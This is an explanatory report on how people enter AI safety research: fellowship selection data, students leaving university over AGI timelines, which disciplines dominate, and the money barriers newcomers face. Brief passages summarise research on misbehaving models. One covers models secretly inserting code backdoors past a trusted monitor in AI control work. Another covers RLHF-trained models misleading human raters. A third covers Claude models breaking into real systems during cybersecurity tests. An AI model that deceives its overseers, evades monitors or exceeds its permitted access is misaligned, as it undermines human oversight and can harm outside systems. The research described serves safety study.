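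Experience requirements can exclude as many people as a degree requirement would. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) covers 69 jobs that eight AI safety organisations were advertising on 17 June 2026. Only 6% were open to people early in their careers, even counting internships and fellowships, and 46% had an explicitly senior title. The count leaves out the leading AI companies and jobs filled through personal contacts. Employers are selective partly because they have too few senior people to supervise beginners. Competition is also strong outside research. MATS hires about 2% of applicants for operations jobs, according to Kidd.

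Fellowships help people get past this barrier, so mistakes in fellowship selection do more harm. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reports that leaders of AI safety organisations repeatedly named a few programmes among the best ways to gain skills. Someone those programmes narrowly reject misses out on both the training and a line on their CV that employers recognise.

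### Blinded review and paid work trials

A programme could hide applicants' names, universities and referees from reviewers until late in the process. MATS's results suggest that hiding where referees work would do little harm to selection, since that information did not improve predictions of mentors' ratings. MATS's analysis instead recommends showing reviewers more prominently which applicants have a referee from an AI safety organisation. That would help reviewers predict whom mentors will choose, but there is little evidence that it would help them find better fellows.

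The evidence for blinding is still limited. Reviewers may have considered references when they set their scores, in which case hiding the references would lose more than the analysis implies. Reviewers can also identify the author of a published paper by searching for its title. And blinding would not help people who have not had the chance to do research, because the research record would still count for half of the score.

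Work tests give such people a way to show what they can do. In summer 2026, 393 empirical applicants evaluated a hypothetical research direction as a test of research taste, the ability to judge which research questions and approaches are worth pursuing. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* found that the test predicted mentors' choices about as well as the composite score did, with AUCs of 0.63 and 0.62. The two were almost uncorrelated, so the test measured something that the score did not. Mentors ranked 47% of those who exceeded expectations on the test and 12% of those who fell below them. In a comment on *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, Nanda said that his stream selected people largely on a work task, without interviews.

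Tests can fail to screen out cheating. MATS flagged 24 people for misusing AI on the research-taste test, and on average they scored as high as the best honest group. Long unpaid tests also favour people with free time. Paying applicants to take them would be fairly cheap. At an assumed $30 an hour, five hours' pay for all 804 people who reached mentor review would cost about $121,000, less than the stipends and computing budgets of three fellows. A full week's paid trial for the 189 people whom mentors ranked would cost about $227,000, a little more than five fellows. But mentors would need time to assess the work, and applicants with jobs might be unable to take a week off.

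Nobody has yet shown publicly that these tests predict how well fellows do, rather than which applicants mentors pick. The summer 2026 programme ended in August, so MATS should now have the ratings it needs to check whether they do. Range restriction would affect that check too, unless MATS also admitted at random a few applicants it would otherwise have narrowly rejected.

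## Dropouts and people without degrees

MATS does not require a degree, so a student with a good enough research record can leave university before graduating to work on AI safety, and a few have. Those who have publicly explained their decision expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence, to arrive within a few years.

### Students who left

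The best-known case is Alice Blair, who enrolled at MIT in 2023 and later dropped out. Forbes interviewed her in August 2025 for a story about Harvard and MIT students who were leaving over AGI. Landymore's *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone* retold the story for the technology site Futurism. Blair said, "I was concerned I might not be alive to graduate because of AGI." She had become a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and had no plans to return to MIT.

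Blair was still in the field eight months later. Her LessWrong profile lists issues of the Center's newsletters up to 10 April 2026, along with a post about demonstrating deceptive AI behaviour to congressional staff. There seems to be no later public information about her. Her original class is due to graduate in 2027. Her case shows that a safety organisation will hire someone without a degree, but because her job is to write about research, it is little evidence of whether such a person can become a researcher.

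The only count of similar cases comes from *College life with short AGI timelines*, an essay by a recent Harvard graduate. It reports that around ten students in Boston dropped out or took a leave of absence because of AGI over three years. Hooper, an opinion blogger for the Times of Israel, called the departures an "exodus", which seems too strong a word for ten people in an area with so many students. The Harvard graduate expected many more to follow, but nobody seems to have published a newer figure.

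Some of the ten may not have gone into AI safety, since students also leave university to join AI start-ups or because they think AI will make their degree worthless. The count also does not separate people who withdrew for good from those who can return, even if a headline says they "dropped out". A leave can last long enough to look like dropping out, as with Adam, the Harvard student who took time off from his studies to go to Redwood Research and has worked there since.

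### How much time a degree takes

Nikola Jurković, a Harvard graduate who had helped run the university's AI safety club, gave Forbes the main argument for dropping out. If AI is going to automate your career by the end of the decade, he said, each year at university is a year taken from a short career. He thought AGI was perhaps four years away. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and critic of the industry, told Forbes that AGI within five years was extremely unlikely.

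The argument is simple arithmetic. If a person has *H* years before AI takes over their work, and spends *s* of them studying, they lose *s*/*H* of their career. To make up for this, the study has to multiply their output in each remaining year by *H*/(*H* − *s*). For two more years of study, the figures are:

| Years until AI takes over the work | Share of career lost | Rise in yearly output needed to break even |
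|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5% | 5% |
| 20 | 10% | 11% |
| 10 | 20% | 25% |
| 5 | 40% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 200% |

Two years of university could easily make someone 5% more productive for the rest of their life, but very few courses would make a researcher 67% more productive.

The Harvard graduate applied the same reasoning to single courses, writing that with less than a decade left, each difficult one takes up "entire percentage points" of a person's remaining productive time. That is about right, since a course that takes 15 hours a week for 14 weeks uses 210 hours, or roughly 1% of ten years of full-time work and 2% of five.

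The result depends almost entirely on *H*, which nobody knows. The same graduate's median estimate of the time until AGI was 20 years at the start of university, three years by the final year, and later five. On those estimates, two years of study would take up 10%, 67% and 40% of a career. A student who dropped out permanently when the estimate was three years would have based that decision on a number that soon changed.

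Most people should also give weight to more than one forecast. Suppose a student thinks a career of five years and one of 40 years are equally likely. If every year of work counts the same, the expected career is 22.5 years for someone who leaves now and 20.5 for someone who studies for two more years, so the study needs to raise yearly output by only about 10%. People who worry about short timelines would object that a year of safety work is worth far more when AGI is close. If the student instead gives equal weight to the share of the career that remains in each case (60% and 95%), the study needs to raise output by 29%. That is still a large increase, but much smaller than the 67% needed if the career were certain to last only five years.

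The table also assumes, often wrongly, that people who leave start useful work the next day and that people who stay do none until they graduate. Over the same five-year horizon, someone who leaves and spends a year studying alone and looking for a job has four years of work left. A student who stays for two years, spends half their time on AI safety and then gets a job straight away also does the equivalent of four years' work, one at university and three afterwards, and has a degree.

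### One student's reasons on both sides

The Harvard graduate came close to doing this. They avoided time-consuming courses, except clearly useful ones such as linear algebra and introductory statistics, and ruled out majoring in computer science or statistics because of the requirements. Harvard let them design their own major instead, which they estimate freed hundreds of hours for AI safety. They spent that time on research supervised by graduate students, field-building and part-time work.

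One international student would probably have left university by their third year if they had been American, but they needed a bachelor's degree to stay in the United States. They also came to see university as a good "waiting room", where a student can learn and keep applying for jobs without leaving a gap on their CV. When friends asked whether to drop out, the student replied, "Drop out to do what?" They encouraged friends to leave if they had a full-time AI safety job or a place on a programme like MATS, but were hesitant about those who planned to study alone and look for work.

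A commenter on *Dropping out isn't a plan* took a similar view. The commenter supported students dropping out to join an alignment organisation that wanted them, but thought many should stay if they could not yet get hired and showed no sign of quickly becoming outstanding apprentices. A job offer is useful evidence because it reflects someone else's judgement of the student. People of 19 or 20 often have little experience of organising months of work without deadlines, and may misjudge how well they would do it.

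The graduate's only regret about their courses was skipping more advanced statistics, which their current work turned out to need. They thought their choices were otherwise close to optimal, but the example shows why it is hard to cut a degree down to the useful parts, since students have to choose courses before they know what their job will involve. In another discussion, someone who had studied psychology and computer science wished they had taken more mathematics and statistics, because they found these especially hard to learn alone.

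A reader of the graduate's essay made a more ambitious case for studying foundations. The reader argued that if most of the value of research comes from rare, exceptional results, a person might do best by spending half their time on obscure theory of uncertain use, even with few years left. But the reader thought an ordinary degree would not contain enough such theory, so the argument supports deep study more than it supports staying enrolled.

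Finishing a degree also doesn't guarantee a place in the field. Another reader had just completed a computer science degree in Canada and was living on savings while applying for fellowships. They thought much of the mathematics had been valuable, but much less of the computer science. In *How do I plan my life in a world with rapid AI*, a computer science student due to graduate in 2028 worried that they could not get a PhD before 2031. That worry may be partly misplaced, since many MATS alumni have no degree beyond a bachelor's.

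In the discussion *Should i drop uni, because of AI?*, a 19-year-old mathematics student in the European Union was thinking of learning a trade after reading *AI 2027*, a forecast of very fast AI progress. Someone who had left a master's course because of AI replied that this was one prediction among many. They advised anyone who mainly cared about their own wellbeing to stay prepared for slow progress, in which case a degree would be most useful as a fallback. They did not regret leaving, but they already had a bachelor's degree and had not left to improve their own life. They also feared that students who left and later regretted it would make people worried about AI look like a cult.

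Another commenter suggested basing the decision on the futures in which it matters most. A student gains little from skipping lectures if civilisation collapses in three years, but may need the degree for decades if it doesn't. This is good advice for someone planning their own life, but it works less well for someone who thinks their research could help prevent the collapse. That student could reasonably make the opposite choice from the same forecast, because the next three years could be the ones in which their work matters most.

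The signal a degree sends to employers may also matter more as AI improves. Applicants can now use AI to cheat on take-home tests, and if employers trust those tests less, they may give more weight to degrees. But some may use supervised tests or paid trials instead.

### Taking a leave of absence

Short timelines are as much a reason to take a leave of absence as to drop out, because both free the same hours. But a student on leave can usually go back if the job ends or the forecast changes. The former master's student also made this point, and noted that many universities allow students to take a break.

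Some students risk more than others by taking a leave. A university may limit how long the leave can last, and a student may lose a scholarship by taking one. International students have the least freedom, because a student visa normally requires enrollment. Students considering a leave may want to check these terms before accepting a job.

Many students can test their interest in AI safety without taking a leave of absence, because the summer round of MATS can often fit between two academic years. A student who gets the extension would need time off, but by then they would have funding, a mentor who knows their work and a much better idea of whether they are good at the research.

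### Self-taught researchers

People without degrees worked on AI safety long before anyone left MIT over AGI. Horgan confirms in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* that Yudkowsky never attended college. Yudkowsky told Horgan he saw no reason to doubt economists who call college mostly a "positional good", something whose value lies in having more of it than others.

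Yudkowsky founded the institute he worked for, so he did not have to persuade an employer to overlook his education. He did have to persuade donors and readers, mainly by writing. He published a book-length plan for safe AI, *Creating Friendly AI*, in 2001. By 2008 he had two papers in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection from Oxford, according to his author biography at Cato Unbound. Readers could judge his arguments directly, and his inclusion in the Oxford collection showed that academic editors took him seriously.

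Chris Olah, a pioneer of interpretability (the study of what happens inside neural networks), had to convince employers to hire him without an undergraduate degree, as he recounts in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*. He first took a year off university to support an acquaintance who was tried and acquitted after police mistook a hobby chemistry lab for a bomb factory. In 2012 Olah won a Thiel Fellowship, which gave him $100,000 to spend two years on his own projects. He told people he could still go back to university afterwards.

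Olah spent about a year on 3D printers and then moved to machine learning. Michael Nielsen, who was writing a textbook on neural networks, treated him much like a graduate student for six months to a year. Olah emailed researchers whose work he had read closely, sometimes spending a week on a single email. One went to Yoshua Bengio, who had advertised for doctoral students. Olah got a place despite having no undergraduate degree, but turned it down. After he gave a talk at Google, Jeff Dean offered him an internship, which lasted two years. He later led OpenAI's interpretability team and left with colleagues to start Anthropic.

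Olah showed his ability through his early research, his talks and the opinion of a respected mentor. Fellowships now ask for similar evidence. But Olah points out that the field was much smaller then and growing quickly, which made it easier to get into. Thousands of people now apply to MATS, a level of competition that someone writing to a lab in 2013 did not face.

Examples like these are subject to survivorship bias. People know about Yudkowsky and Olah because they succeeded, but rarely hear about those who left university to study AI alone and gave up. Olah's success would be encouraging if 20 people had tried this in his day but a warning if 2,000 had, and no one appears to have counted them. The two cases are also not fully independent, because Peter Thiel funded both Yudkowsky's institute and the fellowship that supported Olah.

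A better test would follow everyone who dropped out in a given year, including those who are now hard to trace. The roughly ten people in Boston would be a small start. Thiel fellows would be a larger but unusual group. Olah recalls that some of those who thrived had finished undergraduate degrees before age 20, and that many others had already completed serious projects in software or science.

He tells almost everyone who asks him that they should go to university. He thinks people who do well outside it need to work hard without anyone making them, and that the best sign they can is a large project they have already finished on their own initiative. He also underestimated the downsides of leaving. It made finding friends and romantic partners harder, and because almost all American work visas require a degree, he needed a visa for people of "extraordinary ability".

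### Do elite dropouts lack credentials?

Students who drop out of Harvard or MIT can still show that a very selective university admitted them. If employers value such universities mainly for how they select students, a second-year dropout keeps most of what employers value, but misses the remaining coursework and the chance to prove they could finish. Blair can still list MIT on her CV, and Forbes and Futurism both identified her by her connection to it.

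The students also keep the contacts they made at university. The Harvard graduate met research supervisors on campus and had a close group of friends who helped each other find AI safety jobs. The graduate wrote that one of the most useful things they ever did was spend ten seconds messaging a friend to apply to MATS. A student who leaves a little-known college for the same reasons may have neither a well-known university to mention nor a friend who would suggest applying.

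Olah's Thiel Fellowship gave him a credential other than a degree. The money mattered to him, but he thought the approval mattered more, because adults who had opposed his plans changed their minds once a third party had backed him. Yudkowsky is a clearer example of someone who entered the field without credentials, and he had to found his own institute.

Olah says in his advice about leaving university that people must be able to support themselves. A student who leaves for a salaried job can do this without help from their parents. One who leaves to study alone for a year needs savings, a grant or a family that will pay the rent. There seems to be no published information on how the students who left in Boston paid their rent.

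## Why mathematics, physics, computer science and philosophy dominate

Most AI safety researchers have degrees, but no one has published a count of the subjects they studied. The researchers interviewed for a project at Nonlinear, a nonprofit that supports AI safety work, had all studied at least one scientific or technical field, most commonly computer science or mathematics, but they were not a random sample. ARENA reported that 11 of the 28 people in the fifth round of its London course held or were working towards a doctorate in a technical field, and five had been software engineers for more than a year. Others came from data science, forecasting and neuroscience. But an engineering course would attract technical people even if most researchers in the field had other backgrounds. MATS has published its applicants' level of education but not what they studied.

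The evidence is strongest for computer science and mathematics. Physicists appear regularly in fellows' profiles, though nobody has counted them. There are probably far fewer philosophers, and philosophy belongs on the list mainly because it influenced the early field.

### Applications by track

The tracks that MATS applicants choose are a rough proxy for their degree subjects. The table gives MATS's figures for summer 2026. Applicants could choose several tracks and chose about 1.6 on average, so some appear in more than one row.

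| Track | Applicants | Reached mentor review | Ranked by a mentor | Offers | Offers per applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 1,683 | 638 | 147 | 107 | 6.4% |
| Theory | 687 | 229 | 75 | 36 | 5.2% |
| Policy and strategy | 445 | 201 | 30 | 17 | 3.8% |
| Technical governance | 373 | 157 | 25 | 20 | 5.4% |
| Compute infrastructure | 277 | 69 | 14 | 6 | 2.2% |

The 520 applicants who did not choose the empirical track made up 24% of all applicants but got only 19 of the 126 offers, or 15%. Their chance of an offer was 3.7%, compared with 6.4% for everyone else. The 520 may have been weaker applicants, or there may have been fewer places for the work they wanted to do.

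Tracks describe the work people want to do, which can differ from what they studied. A physicist and a psychologist who want to run experiments on language models both count as empirical.

### What each discipline brought in

Philosophers and mathematicians had an early advantage because there were no capable AI systems to experiment on. The circle around Yudkowsky and Bostrom asked how an ideal agent should reason and act, a line of work that people now call agent foundations. Philosophy already had problems of this kind. In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, a very reliable predictor offers you two boxes. One holds $1,000. The other holds $1 million if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. If the predictor is right with probability *p*, taking only the second box has the higher expected payoff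 when

1,000,000*p* > 1,000,000(1 − *p*) + 1,000,

which means whenever *p* is above 0.5005. Causal decision theorists take both boxes anyway, because the choice can't change what is already inside them. The puzzle is far-fetched for people, but a computer program could really face it, since anyone with a copy can run it beforehand and see what it does. Philosophers can still enter the field this way. The Future Impact Group, which runs a part-time fellowship, was looking for philosophy postgraduates and specialists in decision theory for spring 2025, according to FIG's *AI Policy*.

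Mathematicians worked on the same questions about ideal agents, using logic and probability, and some now study neural networks. One idea they have brought in is singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed. It concerns a quantity called the free energy, which Bayesian statisticians use to trade off a model's fit against its complexity. For *n* data points and an average error of *L*, the free energy is roughly

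*F* ≈ *nL* + λ log *n*.

In an ordinary statistical model with *d* parameters, λ is *d*/2, so every extra parameter carries the same penalty. In a neural network, many settings of the parameters compute the same function, so λ can be much smaller than *d*/2. Researchers estimate λ during training to detect when a network's internal structure changes. Yevgeny Liokumovich, an assistant professor at the University of Toronto, derived further terms of this formula during a 2024 fellowship at PIBBSS, an organisation that brings researchers from other disciplines into AI safety. PIBBSS thinks he might not otherwise have moved into the area.

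Language models gave computer scientists something to test. In *AI Control*, Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues (2023) assumed that part of the system was hostile and checked whether the defences held, an approach familiar from computer security. They treated GPT-4 as a model that might secretly insert backdoors into the programs it wrote. A weaker, trusted model picked out the most suspicious programs for people to inspect. The researchers also played the attacker, looking for ways to get a backdoor past these checks.

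Physicists are used to building simple mathematical models and checking them against noisy measurements, and much of interpretability is similar. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai and colleagues, 2024) applied computational mechanics, a theory from the physics of complex systems, to a small network trained on sequences from a process with three hidden states. An ideal observer of a sequence would assign a probability to each state, and the three probabilities can be plotted as a point in a triangle. The theory predicts that the points for all possible sequences form a particular fractal, and the researchers found that fractal in the network's internal activity. The network therefore represented more information than it needed to predict the next symbol. The researchers knew the hidden states of this toy process in advance, but nobody has such a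 description of ordinary text.

Some physicists in the field work on topics other than interpretability. Adam Dionne, a doctoral student in applied physics who models the collective behaviour of ants and cells, spent a summer at ERA, a Cambridge fellowship, working on safety frameworks for future AI firms (ERA, *Our Summer 2025 Fellows*). Another ERA fellow, Severin Field, a physics graduate and former Intel engineer, studied how experts perceive AI safety (ERA, *Our Fellows*).

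*A genealogy of AI safety*, a history of 18 research directions from 2005 to June 2026, describes new directions appearing, merging and fading, with funding and researchers' attention often years apart. It rejects the simpler account that philosophers started the field and programmers took over when language models arrived. The disciplines were also never cleanly separated. For example, William Newcomb, who devised the two-box problem, was a physicist.

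### How the mix reproduces itself

Mentors mostly propose projects they know how to supervise. SPAR listed 137 projects for spring 2026. Dawn Song and Yiyou Sun of Berkeley offered one on detecting signs of deception inside a model, and Janika Schmitt of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity organisation, offered one on applying lessons from other kinds of regulation to the screening of synthetic DNA orders. A law student could see a way to contribute to the second project but probably not to the first.

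For *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (December 2026), Garg collected the projects and mentor streams that MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp list publicly and labelled them by theme. After reading many such lists while applying for AI safety research jobs, Garg came to see each project as a bet by senior researchers on what is worth pursuing. These bets largely determine what training newcomers can get. The theme labels can't show which degrees mentors want, though, because an interpretability project might suit a mathematician, a physicist or a self-taught programmer.

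The choice of fellows gives more direct evidence. MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* estimates how strongly applicants' scores were associated with being ranked by different kinds of stream in summer 2026. The table converts three of its coefficients into odds ratios. A value of 2 means an applicant one standard deviation higher on that score had twice the odds of being ranked, other scores held equal.

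| Type of stream | Streams | People ranked | Mathematics | Machine-learning engineering | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 8 | 41 | 3.2 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Dangerous-capability tests | 11 | 60 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| AI control and oversight | 13 | 59 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.6 |

Mathematics mattered a great deal for interpretability and little elsewhere. The commentary describes its effect for control as strongly negative, but the coefficient in MATS's table is slightly positive. The samples are small, and the regressions included only applicants with complete scores, so the exact odds are uncertain. Still, the large difference for interpretability suggests that its mentors select people with the kind of mathematical skills the work already uses. The composite score also favours familiar backgrounds because it penalises distant research.

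Preferences like these don't necessarily make a field narrower every year. Suppose technical applicants outnumber others four to one and are twice as likely to get in. They will take about 89% of the places every year if the applicant pool and the preference stay the same. Their share will rise if people from other disciplines see few suitable projects and stop applying, or if new mentors favor people with backgrounds like their own more strongly than earlier mentors did. Nobody has published the data on academic subjects needed to tell whether either is happening.

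Programmes can also change which mentors they choose. After its winter 2023–24 round, MATS planned to make interpretability less dominant and to support governance mentors. It also planned to screen more applicants for software engineering skills, which would favour programmers.

Research priorities can change faster than the supply of researchers. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models towards problems with more direct uses. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, whose team now puts more effort into monitoring models' internal activity and investigating the causes of bad behaviour. A PIBBSS donor wrote in *Why I funded PIBBSS* that large funders had been moving away from both interpretability and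 agent foundations. Someone who learned advanced mathematics to enter either area may find that employers now want a different mix of skills.

### The missing disciplines

The best-known argument for a wider mix of disciplines is *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), by Geoffrey Irving, a computer scientist, and Amanda Askell, a philosopher, who both worked at OpenAI. They noted that developers who train AI on human judgments also train it on human mistakes. People's answers depend on how a question is worded, their biases and how much time they have to think. Irving and Askell were interested in debate, a method in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides which is right. Debate works only if people are better at spotting lies than the systems are at telling them.

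Models in 2019 were too weak to debate usefully, so Irving and Askell proposed that people play both the debaters and the judge. Running these experiments means recruiting suitable participants, designing a fair comparison and telling whether judges are improving. An experimental psychologist does this kind of work routinely, and it requires no machine learning.

In free-text answers to the 2024 survey of about 125 alignment researchers, some respondents said AI safety needs more cognitive psychology, behavioural science, law and sociology, among other fields. They offered few practical ideas for attracting people from these fields.

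Law and political science are useful mainly for governance, though neither is a substitute for having worked in government. Lawyers can work out what powers a regulator has and who is liable when a model causes damage, and political scientists study why governments make or break agreements.

Safety engineers study how accidents happen in complex systems such as aircraft and chemical plants, often because several small problems combine rather than because one part fails badly. A recent example is the series of incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In its September 2026 assessment, Anthropic attributes them partly to the models, which discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, and partly to a misconfiguration that connected them to the internet. Lindsey points out that interpretability can help establish what a model was "thinking"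 in such cases. A safety engineer would also ask why one configuration error was enough to expose outside systems, and what second barrier should have been in place.

PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) is the most direct attempt to widen the field. It describes diversifying both the field's people and its research as central aims. Its first fellowship, in 2022, had 20 fellows. According to PIBBSS, about four had a background in complex systems or physics and another four in neuroscience or computational cognitive science. Its call for the 2025 round named evolutionary biology, neuroscience and dynamical systems theory. PIBBSS says past fellows have gone on to Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute.

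Six of the eight mentors who responded rated the results of PIBBSS's 2024 round at 7 out of 10 or higher. Matthew Clarke, who came from biomedical research, studied sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into simpler "features". He found that some features occur together far more often than they would if they were independent. Aron Vallinder applied ideas from cultural evolution to see whether language models learn to cooperate. But the 12 listed projects lean towards mathematics, machine learning and cognitive science, and none is mainly about law or political science. PIBBSS wanted a better balance of research directions in the next round. It has shown that scientists from outside the field can contribute, but it has hardly tested whether lawyers or political scientists can.

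Governments can fund a wider range of people without asking them to change careers. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) received more than 800 applications for the first round of its Alignment Project and funded 60 projects, in fields including mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. Under such a scheme, economists and cognitive scientists can stay in their own departments, where colleagues can check their methods.

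### Does machine learning have to come first?

The usual reply is that current problems need machine-learning skill before anything else. A psychologist may have a good theory of deception, but someone still has to train the model and build the test. PIBBSS's 2024 review partly supports this, since it lists more technical support for experiments among the improvements needed. A programme with few places could reasonably give them to people who can start at once. Machine-learning skill should become less of a constraint if AI systems take over more of the programming.

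Developers commonly oversee AI models by showing people pairs of answers and asking which is better. They train a second model to predict these choices, then train the original model to give answers that the second model predicts people will prefer. Only people with machine-learning skills can build and run this process, but whether it produces true answers also depends on what people can be persuaded to accept.

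In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues gave people a few minutes to judge answers from models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The training made the models more convincing but no more accurate. People accepted wrong answers 24 percentage points more often on questions about a text and 18 points more often on programming tasks. A team that looked only at the approval scores would have concluded that its model had improved.

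Studies of debate have largely followed the order Irving and Askell proposed, testing people before language models. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported that a dishonest human debater could build a long argument with a flaw that the honest debater could not locate. They found this serious problem before any language model could debate well. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues asked judges to answer questions about stories they could not read in full. Judges were right 84% of the time after hearing two people debate, and 74% after talking to a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024) used language models as debaters, and human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% without debate.

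Research on this problem could start without machine learning. Experiments on people found both a weakness in debate and some evidence that it works, before researchers had models good enough to replace the human debaters. But computer scientists led much of this research, so it is clearer evidence for using the methods of behavioural science than for hiring behavioural scientists. Behavioural scientists might have designed better experiments or found the same problems sooner. A funder could test this by giving several teams the same oversight problem and adding an experimental psychologist to half of them.

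## Money and class barriers on the way in

People usually do some unpaid work before anyone pays them to research AI safety, whatever they studied. Several fellowships now pay well, but newcomers face most of the costs of entry before a fellowship accepts them, and they face some of those costs again after it ends.

### The costs, in order

The first barrier is finding time to study. Most courses and teaching materials are free, but people give up income they could have earned in that time. ARENA covers travel, visas, accommodation and meals for its London course, according to Larkin, but someone with a job still has to get four or five weeks off.

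Part-time research projects mostly pay nothing. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers*, a guide from May 2026, places them one level below full-time paid fellowships and warns that people will probably need to do several in a row to get a strong result. Based on anecdotal evidence, its author thinks the median person who gets into a paid fellowship already has a first-author paper at a top machine-learning conference, or something equivalent. If so, people often have to do unpaid research to qualify for a paid fellowship.

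Universities have the same problem. *Who gets to do science* (2026), an article in the Toronto student newspaper The Varsity, argues that students who can afford to volunteer in a lab early gain experience and mentors that help them win funded positions later. Students who have to earn money during term miss that early experience, and the gap then grows.

Some families pay for research experience. Algoverse runs a free AI safety fellowship and a general AI research programme that charges tuition. A commenter on the *Roadmap* guide put the fee at about $3,000 and compared the programme to coaching for college admissions. Algoverse's founder replied that the programme offers scholarships and helps students who can't get into a university lab. The founder also recalled that at Berkeley, the few research places went disproportionately to students from privileged backgrounds.

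Applications can take dozens of hours. One applicant, yeedrag, spent 22 hours on MATS, 17.5 on the Astra Fellowship and about 61 on seven programmes in total, counting a shared coding test once, and received offers from SPAR, Astra and ERA. At $30 an hour, 61 hours are worth about $1,800. *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* suggests that someone who earns £50 an hour but enjoys applying at weekends might value their time at only £5 an hour. That makes sense for people with free weekends, but people who give up a paid shift to apply lose the whole wage.

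Successful applicants may then have to move. Landlords normally want a deposit and some rent before the first stipend arrives, and a fellow with a lease at home may have to pay for two places at once. MATS spares fellows most of these costs by providing housing and paying for travel. ERA, in Cambridge, pays for travel and for meals during working hours but does not list housing among its benefits.

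After a fellowship, many people have to look for work again. The *Roadmap* guide estimates that the whole move into AI safety takes several months if things go well and a year or more in the median case. *Stop Applying And Get To Work* is by someone who began a full-time transition in March 2025 and spent about seven months mainly on applications. The writer now recommends a different strategy to people who keep getting rejected, but only if they can motivate themselves and have a "sufficient financial safety net". In the MATS alumni survey, one early alumnus said they had spent years applying for any AI safety position that fitted their constraints, and had tried living on short-term grants but found it too stressful.

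Going without job benefits also costs money, especially in the United States, where health insurance is expensive. MIT advises its graduate students to assume that tax could take up to 30% of a stipend, although many pay less. It also warns students with families about the cost of childcare, extra health cover and larger homes. In MIT's *Managing your finances when your spouse can’t work*, a student describes choosing the cheapest insurance and the cheapest campus housing for a couple. Insurance and rent still took close to 75% of the monthly stipend, and the couple had no children.

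### What programmes pay

Pay now ranges from nothing to more than many salaried jobs offer. SPAR's *Research program for AI risks* mentions prizes for the best projects, worth $7,000 in total last year, but no pay. *Mentor*, a 2025 listing for SPAR mentors, called SPAR a volunteer programme. AI Safety Camp, another remote programme, had no money for stipends when it recruited project leads for its 2026 edition, and said any late grant would go only to participants in low-income countries.

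Among the full-time programmes, LASR Labs runs research teams in London, and Constellation's Astra Fellowship places people with mentors in Berkeley. Anthropic also has a fellowship, with workspaces in both cities. The table gives the programmes' most recently advertised rates. The weekly figures for LASR Labs, MATS and Astra are calculated from totals or monthly rates.

| Programme | Length and format | Pay | Pay per week | Housing and food |
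|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp | 3 months, part-time, remote | None | None | None |
| SPAR | 3 months, 5–20 hours a week, remote | None | None | None |
| ERA | 10 weeks, Cambridge | £10,000 | £1,000 | Meals in working hours |
| LASR Labs | 13 weeks, London | £15,000 | About £1,150 | Food |
| MATS | 12 weeks, Berkeley or London | $19,200 | $1,600 | Housing and meals |
| Constellation's Astra | 5 months, Berkeley | $8,400 a month | About $1,940 | Shared meals at work |
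| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months, US, UK or Canada | $3,850 or £2,310 a week | $3,850 or £2,310 | None listed |

MATS pays about $340 a week less than Astra but provides housing, so it is the better deal for anyone whose room in Berkeley would cost more than $340 a week. In London, Anthropic pays about twice as much as LASR Labs, and its fellows have access to benefits that vary by country. But it does not sponsor visas for fellows, so people without the right to work in the US, UK or Canada can't take part.

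The best-paid position is the MATS Residency, which Larkin lists at $155,000 to $285,000 a year plus benefits and up to $25,000 for relocation. It is for people who already have a research agenda, so it does little to help newcomers pay for their first months of study.

### A budget for the first year

The table below compares two people over the same year in London. Both study full-time for three months, wait nine weeks for a fellowship at LASR Labs to begin, spend 13 weeks there and then look for work for four months. Some fellowships involve a longer wait, such as MATS, which will start 19 weeks after its September 2026 application deadline.

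The table assumes that the saver has £5,000 in the bank and no debts, and can live with their parents for £100 a week except during the fellowship. It assumes that the renter pays for their own home all year and repays a bank loan at £50 a week. The cost of living is based on Imperial College London's *Global Early Career Short Research Fellowship*, which gives visiting researchers £950 a week for food, accommodation and other necessities. That rate is for stays of four to eight weeks, and a tenant with a longer lease should pay much less, so the table uses half of it, £475 a week.

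| Stage | Weeks | Stipend | Saver spends | Renter spends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study | 13 | £0 | £1,300 | £6,825 |
| Wait | 9 | £0 | £900 | £4,725 |
| Fellowship | 13 | £15,000 | £6,175 | £6,825 |
| Job search | 17 | £0 | £1,700 | £8,925 |
| Total | 52 | £15,000 | £10,075 | £27,300 |

The saver finishes the year £4,925 better off, while the renter is £12,300 short. At Imperial's full rate, the saver would be £1,250 short, which their savings would cover, and the renter would be £37,000 short.

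Most of the renter's problem comes before the fellowship pays anything, when they need £11,550 and the saver needs £2,200. A higher stipend would help the renter during the job search, but they might never reach the fellowship. Even a place at Anthropic, which would pay about £39,000 over four months, would come too late for someone who can't borrow the first £11,550.

The budget leaves out tax and the rent deposit, which would add to costs, and the food LASR Labs provides, which would reduce them slightly. It also assumes that both people get a fellowship, which most applicants don't. Without one, the renter would be £27,300 short.

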